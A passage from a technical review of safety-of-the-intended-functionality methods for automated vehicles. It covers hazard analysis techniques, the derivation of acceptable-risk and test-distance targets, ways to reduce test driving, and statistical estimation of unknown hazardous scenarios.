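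Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, applied STPA to a level 4 vehicle that comes too close to pedestrians. They considered two hazardous behaviours, failing to stop for a pedestrian in the lane and leaving the lane towards a pedestrian beside it, and derived 14 unsafe control actions. They stress that engineers have to list the hazards at the start, because STPA does not discover them. If the engineers forget a hazardous behaviour, the analysis also misses every unsafe control action and loss scenario that would have followed from it.

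They also criticise the STPA example in Annex B.4 of the 2022 edition. The example equates unsafe control actions, which are wrong commands inside the vehicle, with hazardous behaviour, which is a movement of the vehicle. It also identifies causal factors without first describing loss scenarios. In their view, this could considerably limit the triggering conditions engineers find, because engineers would consider only weaknesses they already know.

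Zhu's more basic objection is that STPA gives little guidance on how to draw the control structure or how to get from an unsafe command to a loss scenario. A braking command could be missing in more situations than experts can list, so they have to brainstorm a few. Graubohm and colleagues, replying to an earlier version of this criticism, accept both points but say they make STPA harder to use, not unusable. The difficulty seems real, because neither of the two existing software tools they tried could record loss scenarios properly, and they built their own tables instead.

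### How long a detector may miss an obstacle

A camera delivers many images a second and one missed frame rarely matters, so a box labelled "detector misses the obstacle" is too crude. STEAM, the error model of Czarnecki and Kuwajima, replaces the box with a pattern of errors over time, such as the total time for which the detector misses the obstacle during an approach. Their companion method, MoSAFE, calculates which patterns are dangerous. It uses guide words to find deviations from the intended driving, such as braking too little or not at all, and then a simple model of the car's motion to calculate how large a deviation must be to cause a crash.

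In their worked example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead and intends to stop 5 metres short of it. At speed $v$ and distance $d$, the braking it needs is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d - 5)},$$

which starts at a gentle 1 m/s². If braking stops for a while, the car gets closer at a higher speed and has to brake harder afterwards. A crash becomes unavoidable when even its maximum of 8 m/s² can no longer stop it in time.

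| Total time without braking | Worst possible outcome |
|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No crash |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | Impact at up to 5.3 m/s, lowest severity class (S0) |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | Impact at up to 7.8 m/s (S1) |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | Impact at up to 10.3 m/s (S2) |
| Over 3.57 s | Impact at up to 15 m/s, highest severity class (S3) |

These limits assume that the interruption comes at the worst moment. In one example, a single badly timed interruption of 2.39 seconds leads to an impact at 6 m/s, as do two interruptions totalling 4 seconds. The method therefore errs on the side of caution, counting some harmless error sequences as dangerous.

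Engineers work back from the braking interruption, through the planner, to the detector errors that could cause it. They record the links in a modified fault tree whose entries are patterns over time, and set an upper limit on how often each dangerous pattern may occur. Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked in simulation that their simplified braking policy adequately represents a smoother, more realistic one. This result supports the calculation, but engineers still have to measure whether a particular detector stays below the limit.

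### A planner with perfect perception

Conrad and Schildbach published one of the fuller analyses, of the motorway planner with the six-second horizon. The planner uses model predictive control. Every 50 milliseconds, it calculates the steering and acceleration that best meet its objectives over that horizon without violating constraints such as collision avoidance.

The analysis used seven methods suggested in the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. These covered the operational design domain and its scenarios, the system architecture, dependencies on other modules, the algorithm, extreme parameter values, conditions known from similar systems, and the motorway environment, which was examined by brainstorming. The analysis listed 14 insufficiencies and 40 triggering conditions, several of them with variants. The methods overlapped, so some findings, such as the wrong-way driver, came from more than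 one.

Some findings are easy to overlook. The planner ignores a car close behind in the same lane because that car's driver is responsible for keeping a safe distance. As a result, the planner may brake suddenly and cause a rear-end collision. It may also wait indefinitely where two lanes merge and nobody clearly has right of way.

Many of the remedies restrict where the function may operate. Conrad and Schildbach raise the minimum temperature from −20 °C to +4 °C and require a fence that keeps large animals off the motorway. They also cap the speed so that the car can always stop within the planning horizon:

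$$v_{\max} = a \times 6\ \text{s},$$

where $a$ is the hardest braking that the road allows. At 10 m/s² the cap is 60 m/s, or 216 km/h. The original specification allowed a friction coefficient as low as 0.15, typical of ice. The car can then brake at only about 1.5 m/s², and the cap drops to about 32 km/h, which is hardly usable on a motorway.

No test has confirmed the list of potential triggering conditions, which are combinations of extreme values. Conrad and Schildbach say a large simulation study would have to confirm that these combinations are relevant. Because there are too many possible combinations to simulate them all, they propose simulating only pairs of extreme values, which could miss a failure that needs three at once.

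For one of the 14 insufficiencies, they know of no specific triggering condition. The planner's optimisation software can fail to find a safe path even when one exists, because of numerical problems that nobody can predict. Trained networks present the same difficulty on a larger scale. A network may detect a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian in the next, nearly identical one, and it contains no readable rule that an analyst could check. Czarnecki and Kuwajima similarly note that an obstacle's colour affects the camera image but may or may not have caused a particular miss. An analyst can name a low sun as a plausible cause, but cannot show this by reasoning alone.

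### Sixteen experts and a drive through Hamburg

Zhu designed a method called scenario-based hazard and fault analysis specifically to find triggering conditions. Experts take a recorded scenario and write down the intended manoeuvres. They then use a look-up table derived from HAZOP guide words to convert each intended manoeuvre into unintended ones. For example, "follow lane" combined with "too little" becomes "deviate from lane". For each unintended manoeuvre that would be dangerous, the experts fill in a grid whose rows are the things in the scene and whose columns are the stages of the driving system, from sensing to action. For each cell, they ask whether that thing could make that stage fail and so cause the manoeuvre.

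In one scenario, the car passes a cyclist who has paused at the edge of the lane, and the dangerous manoeuvre is an unnecessary stop. The experts noted that the cyclist was touching a bicycle rack. The perception software might merge the two into one object, classify it as a vehicle crossing the lane, and make the planner brake hard. A general list of weather and road conditions would be unlikely to include a cyclist touching a rack.

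Sixteen function developers and test engineers took part in four workshops of two and a half hours each. They analysed ten scenarios from 192 minutes of video that Zhu's team recorded in Hamburg traffic. The final catalogue contains 122 conditions, but the session tallies add up to 162, so presumably some conditions came up more than once.

In the last workshop, the experts analysed one scenario with the full method and found 20 conditions. They then filled in the grid without any scenario and found 43 more, although the plan had allowed 100 minutes for the first task and only 20 for the second. One expert said that the method had a "big overhead" and would have preferred to start with the brainstorming. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the experts had just spent an hour and a half practising, and the number of conditions does not measure how useful they are. Still, it gives little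 support to the idea that experts' productivity depends on the elaborate early steps.

Zhu states that nobody can prove such a catalogue complete, because the open world contains infinitely many combinations. She proposes judging whether the analysed scenarios cover the operational design domain. Even full coverage of that domain would not show how much the experts had missed, which has to be estimated statistically.

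In *Leveraging Triggering Conditions for Efficient Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Vehicles*, Zhu, Philipp and Howar (2025) turned triggering conditions into test scenarios and ran them on a virtual driving system in simulation. The scenarios helped reveal weaknesses in the system. A weakness found in simulation is a reason to look for the same weakness in a car on the road, but it does not confirm that the car has it.

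### Letting the data point to conditions

A lidar study at Bosch reverses the order of work, so that experts use recordings to decide where to look. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) uses a Bayesian network, which models how the probability of one thing depends on others. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) applies this kind of network to lidar. Experts chose the factors, including weather and how much of an object is hidden from view, and the network relates them to the rates of correct and missed detections.

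Adee and colleagues add a statistical test that picks out scenes the network does not explain well. Experts study those scenes and suggest other possible causes, which engineers add to the network before running the test again. Adee and colleagues demonstrate the test on real lidar recordings.

This focuses the experts' time where current knowledge is weakest, and it produces frequencies, which a workshop cannot. It needs recorded scenes, though, so it comes later in development than HAZOP or STPA. A factor that improves the statistical fit may also only be correlated with the real cause. If heavy rain and a flooded road usually occur together, the data may not show which of them reduces detections.

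### Language models as assistants

Guide-word analysis consists largely of filling in tables with plausible text, so engineers have started to give the work to large language models. The closest comparison with experts concerns ISO 26262, not SOTIF. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 cases from industrial hazard workshops, all involving a car that produces unintended drive force. Nine language models were given the driving situation and asked to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, then rate severity, exposure and controllability, which together determine the automotive safety integrity level.

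The models were good at naming the people at risk, with most scores above 0.9 out of 1, but poor at rating safety levels. On a measure that gives rare and common levels equal weight, the best score was 0.261 out of 1, by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though newer models may do better. By comparison, two engineers who reviewed each case agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a third settled the rest.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of cases they wrongly placed in the lowest category from 14.9% to 41.0%. That category requires no special safety measures, so these errors are dangerous.

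Wu and colleagues conclude that language models are better suited to exploring hazards and helping with documentation than to rating risk. Their results suggest caution even for those uses. When a judging model compared the models' causal chains with the experts', the best score was only 0.200 out of 1, and a common failure was omitting a critical detail of the situation. Such omissions are a serious weakness for SOTIF because the missing detail may well be the triggering condition.

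*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA, including on an AEB system. Models from four vendors listed losses that were similar in substance but different in number. This similarity is weak evidence, because the models may have learned from similar texts, and listing losses is the easiest step of STPA. The tool's analysis of its own risks is more informative. The risks it identifies include inventing or misapplying safety standards and producing different results from one run to the next.

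*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI agents to write unusual traffic scenarios and a simulator to run them. If the vehicle violates a safety constraint at any moment, the scenario counts as a triggering condition. This filters out scenarios that only sound dangerous. But a triggering condition is only one part of a scenario, so an engineer still has to find which part caused the violation. The simulator also represents the scene with symbols on a coordinate grid instead of realistic images. It can reveal a bad decision about a pedestrian whose position the car knows, but it is poorly suited to finding cases where a camera fails to detect a pedestrian against the sun.

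## Statistical arguments: how much risk is acceptable and how much driving shows it

Safety analysis identifies what can go wrong. Before releasing a car, engineers also need to decide how often it may go wrong and show that it does so no more often than that. ISO 21448 uses a separate quantity for each task. An acceptance criterion is the amount of harm considered tolerable, such as a maximum rate of injuries per million kilometres. A validation target is the test result that would support the claim that the car meets the criterion, such as 300,000 km of driving without unnecessary emergency braking.

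The 2019 text blurred the distinction between acceptance criteria and validation targets, and ISO gave a validation target as an example of an acceptance criterion. The 2022 edition, as quoted by Putze and colleagues, defines the criterion as "representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk" and the target as a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met". The separation is useful because engineers can keep the same judgement about acceptable risk to people while setting different targets for different tests, such as road driving and simulation.

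ISO 21448 sets no figure for acceptable risk or for the amount of driving needed to demonstrate it. Putze and colleagues point out that a manufacturer could even assess every risk in words, since the clauses on hazards, causes and test strategy do not require numbers. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, quote a 2022 EU regulation that also leaves the choice to manufacturers of automated driving systems, who must define their own acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them. Salem and colleagues explain that for driver assistance, the human driver's abilities served as a stand-in for acceptable risk. From level 3 upwards this stand-in is missing, and there is no agreed replacement.

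### Four rationales for an acceptable risk

The 2019 text names two principles that a maker can use to justify a criterion, and the 2022 edition lists four. A maker may also use other rationales.

French engineers use the name GAMAB, or GAME, for the principle that a new system must carry no more risk than comparable systems already in use. The principle works well for a new version of an established braking system. A robotaxi has no obvious predecessor, so somebody has to choose a basis for comparison, and a careful taxi driver sets a much stricter standard than the average motorist. The 2019 text also allows a maker to accept more risk from one hazard if the risk from others falls enough to compensate. Pedestrians, for instance, could then face more risk even though the total risk falls.

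A **positive risk balance** requires the system to prevent more harm than it causes. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, quote a German government ethics commission that would license automated systems only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The weakness of this criterion is that it relies on a forecast of the harm a system will prevent. Junietz and colleagues hold that nobody can prove the balance statistically before the vehicles are on the market.

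Under the **as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)** principle, the maker keeps reducing the risk until further reduction would cost too much for what it achieves. This suits new technology without established good practice, but it does not produce a single number. In one version that Junietz and colleagues describe, a risk above about 1 in 10,000 per person per year, roughly that of dying on the road, is unacceptable, and one below about 1 in 10 million, roughly that of being struck by lightning, can be ignored. Between these limits, which differ by a factor of 1,000, whether a risk is acceptable depends on costs and benefits. For cars, the upper limit is nearly circular because it is based on road deaths.

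The principle of **minimum endogenous mortality (MEM)** starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, which occurs at about age ten. Under the railway standard EN 50126, one technical system may add at most a twentieth of that rate, or about 2.5 deaths per million people per year. Engineers test per kilometre, so to convert this annual limit into a test target, the maker must assume how far people will travel. If each person rides 10,000 km a year in the vehicle, the target is one death per 4 billion km. If each rides only 1,000 km, it is one per 400 million km, which allows ten times as many deaths per kilometre.

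Acceptable risk also depends on who bears it. According to the research that Junietz and colleagues review, people exposed to a risk involuntarily accept about a tenth of the risk they accept at work. A passenger chooses to use an automated car and benefits from it, whereas a pedestrian does neither, so pedestrians may not accept a level of risk that passengers do.

Junietz and colleagues also question whether a new technology should have to beat the old one from the first day. In aviation, each new generation of airliners at first had a higher rate of fatal accidents than the state of the art, but five to ten years later it had the lowest rate. They conclude that makers should release automated vehicles without statistical proof, then monitor them closely and correct what goes wrong. The comparison has limits, as they partly acknowledge, because pilots still supervise an airliner's automation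 and air traffic is strictly supervised. Early passengers and bystanders would also bear a risk for the benefit of later ones, which "at least as good" and "positive risk balance" would both forbid if applied from the first day.

### How often may a car brake for nothing?

AEB shows how a criterion becomes a number. The harm is a rear-end collision after a needless braking. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reconstruct the calculation in the 2022 edition, which takes human driving as its benchmark. If all vehicles in a country travel a total distance $M$ in a year and have $A$ rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

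$$B = \frac{M}{A}.$$

In an invented country where vehicles travel 500 billion km a year and have 500,000 rear-end collisions, $B$ is 1,000,000 km. For caution, the 2022 example suggests using the highest plausible $M$ and the lowest plausible $A$, which makes $B$ longer and the requirement stricter. A safety factor can lengthen $B$ further.

In its simplest form the example treats every needless braking as if it were a collision, so the car may brake needlessly only once per 1,000,000 km. But often there is nobody behind, or the driver behind stops in time. Let $p$ be the probability that a needless braking ends in a collision, and $D$ the average distance between needless brakings. The collisions that the system causes are then $D/p$ apart. This distance must be at least $B$, so

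$$D \geq p\,B.$$

If one needless braking in ten ends in a collision, $p$ is 0.1 and the shortest tolerable distance between needless brakings is 100,000 km.

The value of $p$ has a large effect on the result, and Annex B of ISO's 2019 text shows how to estimate it. In its example, two cars drive along a straight road at the same speed, and the AEB of the car in front brakes for no reason. The AEB works between 5 and 80 km/h and can reach 0.9 g, nearly as hard as a car can brake on a dry road, with the deceleration rising by at most 15 m/s² each second. The driver behind brakes after a reaction time. A computer draws the gap between the cars and the reaction time at random from known distributions, calculates whether the cars collide and at what difference in speed, and repeats this many times. The share of runs that end in a collision is $p$ for that starting speed. The text does not give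 the two distributions, so a manufacturer has to find its own and justify them.

The annex treats needless braking as hazardous only if it lasts longer than 340 milliseconds. Given the limit on how fast braking builds up, the car can lose at most about 3 km/h in that time, which a following driver might hardly notice.

Because $p$ depends on speed, the annex repeats the calculation for each speed limit, using national accident statistics from agencies such as NHTSA in the US. A manufacturer can then concentrate its test driving on the speeds at which needless braking is most dangerous.

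Betschinske and colleagues point out that the benchmark does not account for the rear-end collisions that AEB fails to prevent. Suppose human drivers cause 100 collisions over some distance, and the system prevents 40 of them but causes 100 of its own, the most the criterion allows. There are now 160 collisions, although the system has met the criterion. For a positive risk balance, it would have to cause fewer than 40. The 2019 annex has the same problem, since its stated goal is that a driver with AEB should face no more risk of a rear-end collision than a driver without it.

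Annex C of the 2022 edition generalises $p$ into a chain of probabilities. The tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour is

$$R_{HB} = \frac{A_H}{P(E \mid HB)\;P(C \mid E)\;P(S \mid C)},$$

where $A_H$ is the tolerable rate of harm. The three probabilities are that the behaviour ($HB$) happens where it can hurt someone ($E$), that nobody can then control the situation ($C$), and that the result is severe enough to count ($S$). Suppose the criterion allows one injury per 10 million km. If a car is following closely in half of all cases, its driver fails to stop in a fifth of those, and a tenth of the resulting collisions injure someone, the denominator is 0.01. The car may then brake needlessly once per 100,000 km.

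Putze and colleagues found three flaws in this formula. It should make each probability depend on everything earlier in the chain, since the severity of a collision depends on how the car braked and not only on whether anyone could control the situation. The formula also assumes that only one hazardous behaviour causes the harm. If needless braking and needless swerving can both injure the same people, they have to share one allowance. The standard's example also takes the three probabilities from field data, as if they were the same for every system. A car using a function that works only in traffic jams nearly always has another car close behind, so the probability of this in ordinary driving would be far too low for that function. A manufacturer can fix these flaws, but must then justify each probability for its own system.

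### The zero-event rule

Suppose the tolerable rate is one needless braking per 100,000 km. Driving a test car 100,000 km without one is weak evidence that it meets this rate, because a car with a slightly higher rate could easily get the same result by luck. The stopping rule in both editions sets how far engineers must drive before luck becomes an implausible explanation.

The rule assumes that needless brakings follow a Poisson distribution, meaning that they happen independently of each other, one at a time and at a constant average rate. If the rate is $\lambda$ per kilometre, the probability of exactly $k$ events in a distance $\tau$ is

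$$P(k) = \frac{(\lambda\tau)^k}{k!}\,e^{-\lambda\tau},$$

and the probability of none is $e^{-\lambda\tau}$. A car with a rate worse than $\lambda$ has an even smaller chance of driving that far without an event. For a confidence of $\alpha$, the engineers make this chance no larger than $1-\alpha$. Solving $e^{-\lambda\tau} = 1-\alpha$ gives

$$\tau = -\frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\lambda}.$$

ISO's 2019 text gives this formula but says it shows a rate "greater than or equal to" $\lambda$, which must be a mistake for "less than or equal to".

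At 95% confidence, $-\ln(0.05)$ is almost exactly 3, so the car has to drive three times the tolerable interval, or about 300,000 km, without an event. Engineers can also plan from the start to allow one or more events, in which case the test becomes longer:

| Events allowed | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230,000 km | 300,000 km | 461,000 km |
| 1 | 389,000 km | 474,000 km | 664,000 km |
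| 2 | 532,000 km | 630,000 km | 841,000 km |

Betschinske and colleagues note that the 2022 edition requires no particular confidence level. This is a serious omission, because a maker can shorten the test by choosing a lower level, without improving the car. According to the 2019 text, the test distance at 63% confidence equals the tolerable interval, here 100,000 km. Annex B sets the required distance at this interval and suggests that its other assumptions may be cautious enough to make up for the low confidence. Raising the confidence level from 63% to 99% makes the test 4.6 times as long.

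A 95% confidence level means that a car that is not safe enough would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that a car that has passed has a 95% probability of being safe enough.

The rule can also fail a good car. A car that brakes needlessly once per 200,000 km is twice as good as required, but has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 km without an event. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to brake needlessly only about once per 5.8 million km, which is 58 times as good as required. Allowing a few events in the plan makes good cars less likely to fail, but requires more driving.

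Engineers must decide how many events a test allows before it starts. Suppose they plan for 300,000 km, observe one needless braking, and extend the test to 474,000 km because the table permits one event at that distance. A car exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the original test and a further 2.6% chance of passing the extension, so the risk of wrongly passing it is 7.6%. Each further extension would add to that risk. Betschinske and colleagues rule out such extensions, so a car that fails has to start again.

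According to the 2019 text, an early event may require more additional driving than starting from zero. In a plan that allows one event, a needless braking after 50,000 km leaves 424,000 km to drive, whereas a new zero-event test would take 300,000 km. But starting again with the same software to save distance would be cheating, because it discards the evidence that the event rate may be high.

All these figures hold only if the test driving resembles customers' driving. The 2019 annex gives a sample plan with 50% of driving by day, 35% at night and 15% at dusk, and 60% of all driving at up to 40 km/h. Its weather categories include 5% each for fog, snow and heavy rain, and add up to only 97%. If a maker drives its 300,000 km in Californian sunshine, the results provide no evidence about fog, however high the confidence level. The test data may also not be independent. Twenty test cars that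 share one route pass the same bridges and signs, so they provide less evidence than twenty cars on different roads.

### Why fatality targets reach billions of kilometres

Needless braking is fairly frequent and usually harmless, so the rule requires only 300,000 km, which a carmaker can manage. Deaths are so rare that the same rule requires enormous distances. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the best-known calculation, by the American research organisation RAND. RAND found that a car would have to drive 275 million miles, or about 440 million km, without a death to show with 95% confidence that it matches the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 40 km/h would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

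This would show only that the car is no worse than human drivers. If it is 20% safer, a test needs roughly 10 billion km to have even a 50% chance of showing that it is safer at all, because a 20% difference becomes detectable only after dozens of deaths. RAND estimates that demonstrating reliability on deaths and injuries takes between hundreds of millions and hundreds of billions of miles.

Another common figure is 6.62 billion km for motorway driving, which *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) still uses to illustrate the burden of testing. It is ten times 662 million km, the average distance between fatal crashes on German motorways when the estimate was made. It assumes that the automated car is twice as safe as human drivers, that the test should reach 95% confidence, and that the maker accepts about an even chance that such a car will fail. Over that distance,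 human drivers would have about ten fatal crashes and the automated car about five. The pass mark would be four or fewer, because a car no better than human drivers would achieve that only 3% of the time. The car that is twice as safe would pass 44% of the time.

The assumptions matter more than the exact figure. If the car were ten times as safe as human drivers, it would have a 74% chance of passing a zero-event test of about 2 billion km. If it were only slightly safer, a test of 6.62 billion km would be far too short. In every case the car must stay unchanged throughout the test. At the 33.3 gigabytes per kilometre that Aslam and colleagues report for one research vehicle, recording 6.62 billion km would produce some 220 million terabytes of data.

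No maker can accumulate such distances before release. Only a fleet that already carries customers can, and by then its crash record is the better evidence. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 which suggests that level 3 systems need about as much road testing as current level 2 systems. But they add that the target would be infeasible if engineers derived the distance for level 3 in the same way as for level 2. Makers can realistically afford the amount of testing the draft proposes, but it cannot show that a level 3 car kills fewer people than human drivers do, so that claim has to rest mainly on other evidence.

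### Ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues searched the literature for methods that reach the same confidence with less driving. They work at the Technical University of Darmstadt and at Continental, a supplier of driver assistance systems, which funded the research and would benefit from shorter tests. They assessed ten approaches on four criteria:

- whether engineers can calculate the saving
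- how seriously the approach threatens the validity of the result
- what is still missing before anyone can use it
- whether it works without knowledge of the system's internal design

They describe the ratings as subjective.

| Approach | How it saves driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the acceptance criterion | Allows for hazardous behaviour that harms nobody | Overlooked dependencies between the probabilities |
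| Splitting the hazardous behaviour | Measures a more frequent precursor | Data from older systems may not apply |
| Redundancy | Gives each independent channel an easier target | Channels may share weaknesses |
| Lower certainty | Accepts less confidence or a smaller safety margin | Hard to justify |
| Sequential testing | Allows engineers to decide during the test | Seldom shortens the shortest possible test |
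| Bayesian statistics | Takes earlier evidence into account | No agreed way to weight that evidence |
| High-yield routes | Concentrates on roads where errors are likely | No tested way to correct for the choice of roads |
| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses | Depends on how engineers measure a near miss |
| Virtual road tests | Replays old recordings through a new system | New sensors would have recorded something else |
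| Scenario-based testing | Replaces distance with selected scenarios | No agreed threshold for sufficient coverage |

Splitting the acceptance criterion, the step from $B$ to $pB$ above, worked best. It cut the test distance in the example from 3 million km to 300,000 km. Most of the other approaches save less driving than they seem to, or save it only under conditions that engineers do not yet know how to check.

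For needless braking by AEB, the precursor method counts false collision predictions, which must come before such braking but mostly don't lead to it. If a car makes one false prediction per 1,000 km, engineers can measure that rate quickly. To keep needless braking below one per 100,000 km, they must then show that fewer than one false prediction in 100 leads to braking. At 95% confidence, this takes about 300 false predictions without any braking, or about 300,000 km of driving, which is as much as testing for needless braking directly. The method saves driving only if the engineers can run the new software on recordings from older cars, and they then have to show that the false predictions in those recordings resemble the ones the new car would make. Betschinske and colleagues, some of whom proposed this method for AEB, list that proof as unfinished work.

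Extreme value analysis estimates how often a rare event happens without waiting for it to occur. Engineers record how close the system comes to braking needlessly, fit a statistical distribution to the closest approaches, and extrapolate to the rate at which it would brake. In studies of collisions in ordinary traffic, this gave results consistent with accident statistics and needed much less driving than the zero-event rule. However, the estimates depended strongly on the chosen measure of closeness. Learned perception calls for particular caution: the extrapolation works if serious errors are larger versions of small ones, but a network that has shown no smaller errors may still confidently report a car where there is only a poster.

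High-yield routes would let engineers test more often in difficult conditions, but they would have to weight the results to match normal driving. If tunnels make up 1% of normal driving and 20% of the test, each needless braking in a tunnel should count as only a twentieth of an event. Researchers already use this method, called importance sampling, in simulation, but Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had applied it to road tests. Real routes differ in many ways at once, including traffic, light and road surface, and engineers would have to know how common each combination is. They can safely leave out roads where the function is switched off, such as those above 80 km/h for the AEB system in the 2019 example.

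In sequential testing, engineers compare two possible event rates as the data arrive and stop when one is much more plausible. Unlike the zero-event rule, this allows the test to continue after an event. But Betschinske and colleagues calculate that if the test may wrongly pass a bad car at most 1% of the time, the shortest possible drive is shorter than under the zero-event rule only when the maker accepts a risk of more than about 92% of failing a good car. They also criticise a 2024 proposal for driver assistance, which needs less driving but whose settings no longer limit how often a car that is worse than required passes.

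Researchers support scenario-based testing more than any other approach for automated driving. Engineers estimate how often each kind of scenario occurs per hour, simulate how the car responds, and add up the expected number of hazardous events. The sum includes only the scenarios on the list, and engineers need road data to check whether the list is complete. This is one reason Betschinske and colleagues conclude that no approach can fully replace road testing. They also found that none of the ten approaches is both widely accepted and fully worked out. Combining several could still help, for example by replaying recordings from difficult routes and counting precursors to needless braking instead of the braking itself.

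### How much earlier evidence counts

With Bayesian statistics, a maker can calculate how much test driving it can save by using results from earlier vehicle programmes. Engineers begin with a prior, a probability distribution for what they believe about the rate of needless braking before the test. They update it with the test results and stop testing when they are, for example, 95% sure that the rate is low enough. Unlike the confidence level of the zero-event rule, this 95% is the probability that the car itself meets the target, but it is only as reliable as the prior.

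A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, again gives 300,000 km if no event occurs and 474,000 km if one does. The formula in the standard goes back to a Bayesian paper on software testing. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near zero and requires only about 192,000 km if no event occurs. Choosing it over the flat prior cuts the required driving by more than a third without adding any evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics does not in itself justify a shorter test, and they recommend the flat prior for now.

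Real earlier evidence is a better reason. If a previous model drove $b$ kilometres without an event and the engineers count all of them, the flat prior leaves

$$\tau = -\frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\lambda} - b.$$

With $b$ at 200,000 km, the new car needs only 100,000 km more. But if the new car has a different camera, the engineers might count half of the old distance and drive 200,000 km, or count none of it and drive 300,000 km. There is no standard method for deciding how much to count, and a maker under pressure to release a car has a reason to count more. A reviewer should therefore ask how much of the confidence comes from the new car's own driving.

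### What a software update does to the count

A software update raises the same problem within a single model. The 300,000 km were driven with the old software, so they do not directly count for a retrained detector, which may brake for things the old one ignored. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes can shift a system's behaviour considerably. If the system brakes needlessly during the test, the distance already driven often stops counting too, because the engineers fix the cause and the repaired system needs a new test. The 2019 text recommends that makers define in advance what will reset the distance counter to zero.

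A maker that updates its cars every month and repeats a 300,000 km test each time would need to drive 10,000 km a day, which twenty cars could manage. It could not complete a test of billions of kilometres within a month.

Replaying recordings can save much of this repeated driving. If only the software has changed, engineers can feed it the sensor data from the earlier test and check whether it would have braked. This works well for AEB, because unnecessary braking is visible in the replay as soon as it begins. It works less well for a car that steers itself, because once the new software chooses a different path, the recording no longer matches what the car's sensors would have recorded. New hardware causes a similar mismatch, since a camera with a different resolution or position produces different images. The supplier ZF announced in 2021 that it could convert old recordings into the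 data new sensors would have produced, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published details or validation.

Replay can also overstate how much a network has improved. If engineers use the same recordings to find errors, retrain the network and test it again, the network may improve more on those recordings than on the road. Replay provides independent evidence only if it uses recordings that engineers kept out of development.

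### Low averages and particular roads

Under the 2019 text, a structure that always triggers AEB is not acceptable just because the fleet average is low. The 2022 edition broadens this rule by requiring that no known scenario could lead to "an unreasonable risk for specific road users".

Suppose 100,000 cars each travel 10,000 km a year. At one needless braking per 100,000 km, the fleet is allowed 10,000 a year. Suppose also that one metal bridge always triggers the brakes and that a single owner crosses it 400 times a year on the way to work. Those 400 brakings use only 4% of the fleet's allowance, so the fleet average can still meet the criterion. But this owner's car brakes needlessly every 25 km on average, 4,000 times as often as the criterion allows, and each braking exposes the drivers behind to the risk.

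The test drive would probably miss the bridge, because 300,000 km covers only a small part of a country's roads. If the maker learns of the bridge anyway, from a customer or a test driver, it cannot use good results elsewhere to offset the problem. It has to change the system or restrict where the function works.

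## Estimating hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed

A metal bridge that always triggers a car's brakes belongs to area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, until somebody drives over it and reports the problem. Engineers cannot test such a scenario directly, but they can estimate how often a car will meet something new and deliberately search for new hazards.

The 2019 text called only for an acceptable effort to address unknown hazardous scenarios. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), under the 2022 edition makers should reduce the probability of hazardous behaviour in unknown scenarios to an acceptable level and show this with statistics-based testing. Makers therefore need to estimate that probability, which a record of their effort does not provide.

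### What the size of area 3 means

The size of area 3 is not a count of scenarios. Anyone can split "a car cuts in" into a thousand scenarios by varying the gap and the speed, and the road is no more dangerous afterwards. What matters is the total risk,

$$R_3 = \sum_{i} f_i\,h_i,$$

where the sum runs over the unknown hazardous scenarios, $f_i$ is how often a car meets scenario $i$ per kilometre, and $h_i$ is the average harm per encounter. Suppose one unknown scenario occurs every 10,000 km, and 1,000 others occur once per billion kilometres each. If all are equally harmful, the single scenario contributes 100 times as much risk as the other 1,000 together.

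Engineers also cannot always obtain $f_i$ by multiplying the frequency of a traffic situation by the frequency of a triggering condition. According to the 2022 edition, the two generally depend on each other. For example, a low sun and the end of a traffic queue may each be uncommon, but commuters encounter both at the same hour.

Whether a scenario is "known" depends on who is assessing it and when. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, counts a scenario as known if it comes from real observations, an existing database or expert knowledge. Two teams with different databases therefore have different sets of unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3). Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, give the example of a kangaroo, which would be an obvious scenario to list in Australia but an unusual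 one in Germany.

Area 3 can also grow even if the car does not change. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) gives the example of electric scooters, whose arrival nobody had foreseen and which many datasets lack. A detector trained on such data would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. This may be harmless unless a later filter rejects pedestrians who move too fast, as in the 2019 text's skateboard example.

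### Counting the types seen once

Biologists face a similar problem when they want to know how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. The usual answer is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If engineers have recorded $n$ encounters and $m_1$ types of encounter appear exactly once among them, the probability that the next encounter is of a new type is about

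$$\hat{M} = \frac{m_1}{n}.$$

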